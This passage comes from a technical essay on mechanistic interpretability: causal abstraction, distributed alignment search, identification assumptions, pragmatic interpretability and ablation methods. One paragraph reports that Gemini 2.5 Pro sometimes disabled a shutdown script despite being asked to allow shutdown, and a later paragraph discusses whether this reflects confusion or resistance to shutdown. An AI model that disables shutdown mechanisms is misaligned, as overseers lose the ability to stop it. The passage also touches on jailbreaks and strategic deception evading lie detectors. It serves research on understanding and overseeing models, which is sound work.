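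Different weights would not solve the problem. If we replace 0.99 with a number w closer to 1, the fraction becomes (1 − w)/(1 + w), so the band of failures narrows. But at w = 1 the output is 0 for every input that has at least one matching pair, and the network can no longer distinguish a matching pair from a mismatched one. No network of this kind can carry out the algorithm on all real inputs, because its output varies continuously with its inputs. If the output is above the cut-off when a = 1 and b = 0, it must still be above the cut-off for some tiny positive b, although the right answer has changed by then. Reversing the cut-off only moves the failure to other inputs.

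Redrawing the border so that a tiny difference counts as "same" does not work either. With a = 0 and b = 0.001, the network outputs "not alike", so the second pair has to count as different. With a = 1 and b = 0.001, the network again outputs "not alike", but the first pair now counts as different, so the second has to count as the same. A yes-or-no variable for the second pair cannot have both values at b = 0.001.

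A high-level model with continuous variables avoids the problem. Its two intermediate variables are the differences a and b, and its output compares them as the network does. This model matches the network on every input. It still matches when someone writes arbitrary numbers into the first layer, because the later layers receive only the two sums. The network therefore compares two magnitudes. Describing it as comparing two yes-or-no judgements is also correct, but only for inputs outside the narrow band.

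The formal definition allows for such a range, since the functions that translate groups of activations may be undefined for some values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues recommend defining them only for states that some permitted input produces. In a larger version of the network, each object is one of three shapes, and each shape is a fixed vector of two numbers. Any two of these vectors are between 1.3 and 1.6 apart, measured by adding up the differences between their coordinates, so no mismatched pair is anywhere near 199 times as far apart as another. There are 81 possible inputs, so patching one group from any input into any input gives 6,561 cases, and patching both groups, each from its own source input, gives 531,441. The researchers checked all of these cases in code and found that the network and the algorithm agree in every one.

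The smaller network implements the algorithm only under this restriction. The rule for B₁ checks whether two units are equal, so it would also classify the values 5 and 5 as "same". Setting the units to these values makes a equal to 10. With a matching second pair, the sum is then 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network's answer is "not alike" where the algorithm's is "alike". No input makes both units positive, so the restriction excludes this state. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore about a set of inputs and the states they produce. Steering often moves activations outside these states, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept that an analysis based on steering may reveal how to control a network without revealing how it reasons. Whether such unnatural states can still be evidence about the natural mechanism is a separate dispute.

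Some groupings fail even when the test is limited to natural states. To illustrate the merging of values, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing ½(|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂). As before, two ReLU units supply the absolute difference. They merge the values of these units into one yes-or-no variable, whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the high-level model outputs x₁ if the variable is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no". This model matches the network on every ordinary run. But if the network runs on (1, 3) with the two units set to their values from a run on (8, 3), which are 5 and 0, it outputs ½(5 + 1 + 3) = 4.5, whereas the high-level model outputs 1. The merged model therefore fails the definition it is meant to illustrate, even though every copied value comes from a real input. It fails because the rest of the network uses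 the size of the difference, while the merged variable keeps only its sign.

A probe could easily decode the yes-or-no variable from the two units, and the high-level model gives the right answer for every input. Only the intervention shows that the network does not use the variable the way the high-level model does.

### Changing the coordinates

The researchers chose the weights of these networks by hand so that each variable would have its own units. But a trained network usually spreads a variable over many units, each of which also helps encode other variables, so no grouping of whole units will match the algorithm.

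The second operation, translation, deals with this. It re-describes the network's state in new variables by means of an invertible function, or alignment map, so that no information is lost. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that should be true only if both are 1. The two hidden units are

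h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

which is the input vector turned through 20 degrees. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means "true". It is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative in the other three cases, so the network always gets the right answer.

To test whether the network has one variable for each input, we can run it on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If h₁ stood for the first input, this would change the answer to "true", but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The test fails only because it uses the wrong coordinates. Rotating the hidden state back through 20 degrees gives y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which is the first input, and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which is the second. Copying y₁ from the same source run gives the hidden units the values they have for (1, 1), and the answer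 becomes "true".

An alignment map can also help with the two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, where changing one also changed the reading of the other. A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot align both features with perpendicular axes. A more general linear map can use the two readings as coordinates. Changing the first coordinate then moves the vector in a direction that leaves the second reading unchanged. With respect to these two features, the edit now satisfies Woodward's condition M4.

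Setting y₁ changes both hidden units, and both still depend partly on the original input, so it is not a hard intervention on either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore use their broader notion of intervention, which also covers steering, and require only that a set of edits combine as hard interventions do. Edits to two different variables must give the same result in either order, and if the same variable is edited twice, only the last edit must count. Fixing one digit of a whole number meets both conditions, so each digit can be a variable. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because a second flip undoes the first. Every translation yields a set of edits that meets both conditions.

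Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two operations into what they call abstraction-under-translation. An algorithm H is an abstraction-under-translation of a system L if some permitted alignment map turns L into a model that has H as a constructive abstraction. They propose defining implementation this way, so that L implements H if and only if the relation holds for a suitable class of alignment maps. The class might contain only rotations, or all invertible linear maps, or all invertible functions.

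The definition has to include the class because translation can turn a variable that does nothing into a cause, as another of their examples shows. A circuit for the same-or-different task has two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it, so D₁ affects nothing. Suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. This translation is invertible, and in the new variables the circuit is the algorithm that judges each pair and compares the judgements. But setting B₁ to 1 while leaving B₂ alone means fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewriting D₂ so that it depends only on whether the second pair matches. The output changes only because D₂ was rewritten, but in the new description the change is an effect of B₁.

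Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count even this as implementation, since anyone who knows the translation can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. They add that an implementation may explain very little, and that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. They acknowledge that without limits on alignment maps, nearly every network would implement every algorithm for its task.

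### Learning the coordinates

In the 20-degree example we knew which rotation to use. For a trained network someone has to find it, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. Earlier methods tried one group of units after another. DAS instead learns a rotation by gradient descent, the method of many small corrections that also trains the network itself. It works as follows:

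1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a site in the network, and decides how many of the site's rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the algorithm's answer for the base would be if one variable took its value from the source. Suppose that the base is (A, A, B, C), whose pairs are not alike, and that the first pair of the source is mismatched. With B₁ taken from the source, both pairs of the base count as different, so the target answer is "alike".
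3. The network runs on both inputs. The method rotates the site's activation in each run, replaces the base run's coordinates for B₁ with those from the source run, rotates the result back, and lets the later layers recompute.
4. A loss measures how far the network's output is from the target answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss over many pairs of inputs, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

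If h and s are the site's activations on the base and the source, and R is the rotation, the state that step 3 puts into the network is

R⁻¹(P₀Rh + P₁Rs),

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the target answer a high probability.

The finished alignment's score is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patching tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. An IIA of 100% over all permitted inputs means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment. A lower score counts as approximate abstraction.

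Because IIA is an average, it can hide systematic failures. Suppose the differences a and b in the small ReLU network both vary evenly between 0 and 1. The smaller is then below 1/199 of the larger in only one case out of 199, so the score on such inputs would be about 99.5%, even though no yes-or-no variable fits the network in every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow for other measures, including one that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions. Wang and colleagues' search for worst cases in GPT-2 small showed that the choice of measure can matter a great deal.

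IIA is also stricter than the average logit differences that Wang and colleagues report for their patches. It counts every pair of inputs separately, whereas readers cannot tell from an average how many pairs go against the prediction.

### The first results

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network they had trained on the same-or-different task. Each object was a random vector, and the network always gave the right answer, even for vectors it had not seen in training. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task and so cannot be distinguished by inputs and outputs alone: one that stores both relations, one that stores only whether the first pair matches, and one that stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. The table gives the best IIA for the first layer. Guessing would score roughly 0.50.

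| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of units | Whole units closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With a rotation, the match in the first layer is perfect, but a researcher who had not used one would have concluded that the network does not use the obvious algorithm. An algorithm that stores both relations also stores the first, so the high score for the first relation alone is not evidence for a rival account. The best score for both relations drops to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, so a researcher who had looked only at those layers would have missed the two relations. Each score is the best of three attempts and was measured on the same input pairs used to train the rotation, so the scores show that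 a matching rotation exists but not how well it would do on new pairs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers treat this experiment as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. The results from the small networks support that claim, but the rise in the large ones suggests that, with enough dimensions to search, DAS can find useful directions in a network that has learned nothing.

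In a second experiment, they found that two perfect scores can mean different things. They used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, for pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The algorithm has a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found coordinates in the ninth layer that matched this variable with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside those coordinates and found a part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the coordinates held the two words separately, and copying both words also copied the relation between them. The same test on the same-or-different network gave an IIA of 0.51, which suggests that this network stores the relation itself rather than the objects.

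Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studies the language model Alpaca using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal abstraction to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. But a high IIA does not prove that a network uses the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that an alignment map, even a linear one, can link two directions that are unrelated in the network's ordinary computation and still pass the test.

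## The case for stated assumptions, and the pragmatic reply

Joshi and colleagues argue that many claims about mechanisms are unsupported because researchers do not say, before the experiment, what quantity they want to know. For example, the claim "this head represents the subject" does not specify a quantity, so it is unclear which results would count for or against it.

The case for stated assumptions draws on causal inference, the study of when data support causal conclusions. On this view, a researcher should first name an estimand, the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For a chat model that refuses harmful requests, the estimand might be the change in the refusal rate when the researcher overwrites one layer's activation with a chosen vector. The researcher should then state the intervention class, meaning the changes that count as tests, because replacing an activation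 with zeros, an average or a copied activation can give different answers.

The last step is to describe the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Researchers can therefore determine the estimand's value without knowing which hypothesis in the class is true.

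### Three kinds of question about refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a model's refusals, including the case of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around them.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
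|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change to the activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

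Decoding is weak evidence that a layer causes the refusal, because the layer may only be correlated with it. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent words, and affect both this layer and the refusal by separate routes. An intervention can rule this out, though it cannot show that no other part of the network would have the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching does not reach the third rung. The standard recipe for a counterfactual is to infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Patching, they argue, carries out only the middle step. This seems too strict for questions about activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the input as the only background condition, because a network adds no randomness of its own. Rerunning the jailbroken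 prompt with one activation changed therefore gives the counterfactual answer exactly. (If the model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.)

The hard counterfactual questions are about higher-level variables. One example is whether the model would have refused if it had judged the request harmful. Answering that requires a justified translation of "judged the request harmful" into activations. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question.

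### What the available interactions can reveal

Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can identify depends on the interactions available to them. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetised. Nobody can tell which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but they can with a magnet. Similarly, if every positive text in a dataset is about films and every negative text is about airlines, researchers cannot tell from the activations on those texts whether a direction stands for sentiment or for topic.

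The same limit affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that represents each activation with a few features from a long list, then tries to rebuild the activation from them. If the network could use any number of features, one could transform them with any invertible function, reverse the transformation before rebuilding, and get the same result. Requiring the network to use only a few narrows the choice of features, but different lists can still work about equally well.

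The right kind of data can narrow it further. A variant called the sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers them, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method will not separate them. Joshi and colleagues add that even a uniquely recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

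### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a causal claim has no clear meaning until its authors state the assumptions behind it. They checked ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, for what kind of claim the abstract made, whether the main text stated any assumptions, whether the paper tested them, and whether it used a validation score instead of stating them. A validation score, such as IIA, measures how well an explanation does on some test.

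By Lin and Liu's coding, none of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five relied on a validation score alone, and three partly did. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

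Some of this coding is harsh. Lin and Liu record no such test in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues did search for worst cases to test whether the circuit was complete, and they found large gaps.

Lin and Liu also had two people independently code 30 papers. The coders disagreed often enough that the number of papers substituting validation for identification was 19 under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions was only 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu regard as robust the result that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could not have seen such a section. This result therefore adds little to the finding from the first ten papers.

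Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, with human oversight. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording suggested a higher rung than the method could support, for example when a paper used a probe to conclude that a model "encodes" something. The figure falls to 47% when conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused, and the same model gave 41.9% when it repeated the task through an automated procedure. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers might take the wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

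Neither audit gives a precise rate, but the proposed remedy does not depend on one. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what identification strategy supports it. In the main text, authors should list their assumptions, give evidence for each, say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed.

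For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which GPT-2 small does the task, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims. They accept that such lists could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could cast doubt on.

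### What a perfect score leaves open

A tiny network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification". The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. A common test of a circuit's faithfulness is to set everything outside the circuit to zero and check whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass perfectly.

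Testing additional ordinary inputs would not help, because all three circuits give the right output every time. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, since it rules out the pair, which is the full mechanism, and gives no way to choose between the other two. We can settle which circuit is right by running the network with X = 0 and setting one unit to the value it would have if X were 1, because each circuit predicts the output from its own units alone.

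| | Output on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |

A score measures how well one explanation does on a set of tests, but identifying a mechanism also requires that no rival does equally well. The slogan is therefore right about any single score, though validation experiments can sometimes identify a mechanism. The two patches in the table are the kind of test that IIA counts, and here they rule out all but one of the candidate circuits. They can do this because there were only a few candidates and we knew which interventions would distinguish them. In a large network, researchers usually know neither all the rivals nor the interventions that would distinguish them.

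### Error bounds for a causal claim

A researcher who has named an estimand still has to measure it on a limited number of prompts and patches. Many researchers also watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes ordinary error bounds misleading. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, deals with both problems. It writes a causal claim as an average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

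where X is drawn from a declared population of inputs, I is drawn from a declared population of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In a patching experiment that tries to repair a corrupted run, the score is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores:

Y = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is the logit difference in that run. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

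If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030. To let the researcher check the results after every test, Asiaee divides δ among the checks, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bounds hold at every check. The researcher can then stop at any time, but the margin after 2,000 tests grows to 0.070.

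A second method makes the margin much smaller. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets after each test that the scores do not average m. If m is correct and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rejects any m for which the gambler reaches that amount. When the scores vary little, the method soon rejects wrong values. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

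Researchers may look for failures as they go, but they must then give less weight to the interventions they oversampled so that the average still describes the declared population.

The certificate covers only that average. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on indirect object identification, and all of them restored about 96% or 97% of the behaviour. The circuit with only the three Name Mover heads was certified for at least 90% recovery after 110 tests, and the 13-head circuit after 102. Both certificates are sound, but they are little evidence of how GPT-2 small finds the name, because the Name Movers only copy the answer, and restoring them recovers it however the earlier heads computed it.

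Measured agreement also depends on the population of interventions tested. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test the compressed version, he replaced some of those units' values in both networks with their values on another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimating a quantity from limited data, and that establishing whether an explanation captures the causal structure is a separate problem, called identification.

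### Judging explanations by their use

Pragmatists question whether researchers need to solve that second problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team says it gave up on complete reverse-engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. It now chooses a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and a proxy task that can measure progress towards it on present models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

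The team's best argument is its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. These measures improved, but Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little from the first half of 2024. The team learned more when it turned to tasks where the method could fail. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better for detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name.

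In another case, which did not involve activations, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by having to both finish the task and accept the shutdown. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

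The pragmatic position still has a place for understanding. The team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if understanding the phenomenon would serve the larger goal. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar standard to models' explanations of their own behaviour, judging them by whether they help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" describes a foolish policy, but if it is accurate, a safety team can use it to predict exactly which harmful requests will get through.

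This view has a respectable history in the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims at theories that correctly predict what we can observe, and that we can accept such a theory without believing what it says about hidden mechanisms. A pragmatist can add that if two explanations lead to the same predictions and successful interventions, we lose nothing by using either.

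Judging explanations by their usefulness could let researchers accept any explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to avoid this. Researchers can choose the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation to consider, and the measure of error. Once they have chosen, the network determines which explanation has the lowest average error. Explanations may still tie, as circuits A and B did, and researchers should then report all of those with the lowest error.

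The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similar illusions can arise in a practical task. The paper tested probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The probes did better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights.

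Other critics want more than useful explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that the field should aim for causal explanations of what is really in the model. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still aims to understand networks fully and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that once methods must beat simple baselines on a task, only work that does so survives, whether or not it produced understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing ambitious science but thinks too many already do, because researchers tend to find such work most appealing.

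### When success will carry over

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic standard still depends on identification, which it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if the task rules out explanations that would also pass it but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's weights that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They say the second failure was predictable because the training data never determined which features should carry over.

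The DeepMind team had predicted the opposite, and experiments on new data exposed the error. The team also knows that a proxy can mislead. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends testing on different data and looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal.

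Such tests are still necessary because identification results hold only under their assumptions. A theorem may guarantee that a method recovers sentiment if sentiment and topic vary separately, but researchers still have to check that they do. Applying a causal effect to a new setting requires further assumptions about how that setting differs from the old one, the subject of transportability theory. When the assumptions are stated, researchers know in advance which ones to check and what failure to expect if one is false. This is most useful where they cannot test directly, as with jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

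In the shutdown experiment, the model's compliance with a clear instruction fits the hypothesis that it had been confused, and its written reasoning supports this. But compliance alone would fit equally well with a weak tendency to resist shutdown that such an instruction can override. Anyone who can always include the instruction may not need to know which explanation is true. The difference would matter in a setting with no instruction about shutdown and no unfinished task, where a model that was only confused would have no reason to resist.

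Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks do not require a unique mechanism. They suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work under any invertible linear transformation of the activations, that steering may need only the group of directions that carries a concept, and that editing a single fact requires the individual variables. In the network with two copying units, any of the three circuits is enough to predict the output on ordinary inputs. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1 has to know about both units, because disabling A alone does not change the output.

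## Whether an effect measured at a few values holds elsewhere

A patch measures the effect of changing one site from one value to another against one particular background. A claim about a mechanism also covers other values at that site and states in which several sites have changed. Woodward's notion of invariance concerns how far an effect extends across such changes, but an experimenter sees only a few points. An interventionist can take more measurements to find out how far the effect extends. Joshi and colleagues would want a stated assumption for every extrapolation beyond the measured points, and a pragmatist would wait to see whether predictions fail.

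### Causes that single interventions miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) starts from a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time would show no effect from either rock. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the network with two copying units has the same structure.

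The example uses all-or-nothing causes, but Mueller argues that the same problem arises when effects come in degrees, as they do in a network, wherever a response levels off. Suppose a unit computes σ(8A₁ + 8A₂ − 4), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The result is 0.02 if A₁ and A₂ are both 0, 0.98 if one of them is 1, and almost exactly 1 if both are. If both start at 1, ablating either one lowers the result by only 0.02, but ablating both lowers it by 0.98. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and most thresholds would exclude both A₁ and A₂.

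Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. Raising A₁ from 0 to 1 while A₂ is 0 increases the result by 0.96, so this test detects the cause that ablation missed. The test requires an input on which both components are off.

Mueller concedes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes contribute to one effect in these models, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. Preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and also stops a second cause from acting, is better documented. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's can hit it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of preemption in a language model.

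In a chain of causes, C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolling toward a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The equations Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X have the same structure. Y responds to Z and Z responds to X, but an intervention on X alone does not change Y.

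The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives two conditions that together guarantee that C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must go through B. The first condition fails if, for example, C responds only when B exceeds 5, but A can raise B no higher than 3. Setting B directly to 6 then changes C, but no change to A does. The second condition rarely holds for single units or heads, because a network has many parallel paths. Mueller notes that a layer's entire residual vector could meet it, but such a large unit is hard to interpret.

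A study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists found a circuit that included a feature promoting the next item in a sequence. The circuit showed nothing leading into this feature, because the search kept only features that affected the final output. Mueller later repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing lists. Mueller advises treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects.

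### Self-repair

Self-repair, the kind of compensation that GPT-2 small's backup heads provide, can hide most of a component's importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three Name Movers together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each head individually.

They also prove that measurements of one part at a time in the intact network can fail to reveal a backup. For example, let the output be Y = P + (1 − P)B, and let N be a unit with no outgoing connections. When P, B and N are all 1, these measurements don't distinguish B from N, because their activations are equal and neither a small change nor a full ablation of either one affects Y. If P is then set to 0, Y equals B, so ablating B changes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating N still has no effect.

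Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Movers for depth and for the damage they caused, the 94% fell to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disturbed. However, a researcher must already know the main heads to use the method.

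Some self-repair happens without any backup, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimate that, on the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, rescaling made up for about 30% of that effect on average.

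Self-repair can also happen because components that normally oppose the output stop doing so. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one by one, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually lost almost all their effect.

### The choice of replacement value

Every ablation replaces the original value with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists options beyond zeros, averages and copied activations, including a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible. Because scores can vary greatly with the method, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same heads by removing them and by patching in two directions.

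The choice can affect which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered published circuits to make pairs of equal size. On most tasks, they replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, and counted a circuit as better if its answers on new prompts matched the intact model's more often. They then checked whether the same circuit also did better on a standard faithfulness score, which compares the full output probabilities.

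One task was to complete a span of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Here the better circuit was the one that more often gave a later year. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the score also used activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs that were ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often on average. But zeros are not always the worst choice. When the published circuit for indirect objects was compared with altered versions of itself, the ranking was wrong in 33.9% of pairs with averages and only 3.9% with zeros.

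Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is better by using activations from other prompts, so these figures cannot show that such activations are the right replacement. They do show that the ranking depends on the replacement, probably because the parts inside the circuit receive altered inputs and respond to them. When the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals, they reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.

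A stricter approach is to test many values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of the claim that a neuron exceeds some level exactly when a token is a variable containing a string. If the claim is true, changing the neuron to any other natural value above that level should not affect performance. Similarly, setting a part that the researchers call irrelevant to any value it takes in ordinary text should not affect performance. Woodward requires this of claims about a range of values. The second requirement alone proved much harder to meet than a test that replaces the part's value with its average, which the researchers used instead.

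Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. If a site has activation a on one statement and a′ on the other, let m be the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the site's own value in place, −1 gives it the other statement's value, and 0 gives it the midpoint. If a = 3 and a′ = 1, ablating with zero is a dose of −2, well past the other statement's value. If a′ is 2.8 instead, it is a dose of −29. A researcher who ablates with zeros on many prompts therefore gives each prompt a different, unchosen dose.

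The researchers tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various doses and measured the contribution E of 81 later components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. For doses between −1 and 1, a straight line describes the response well:

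E(λ) = own + γλ,

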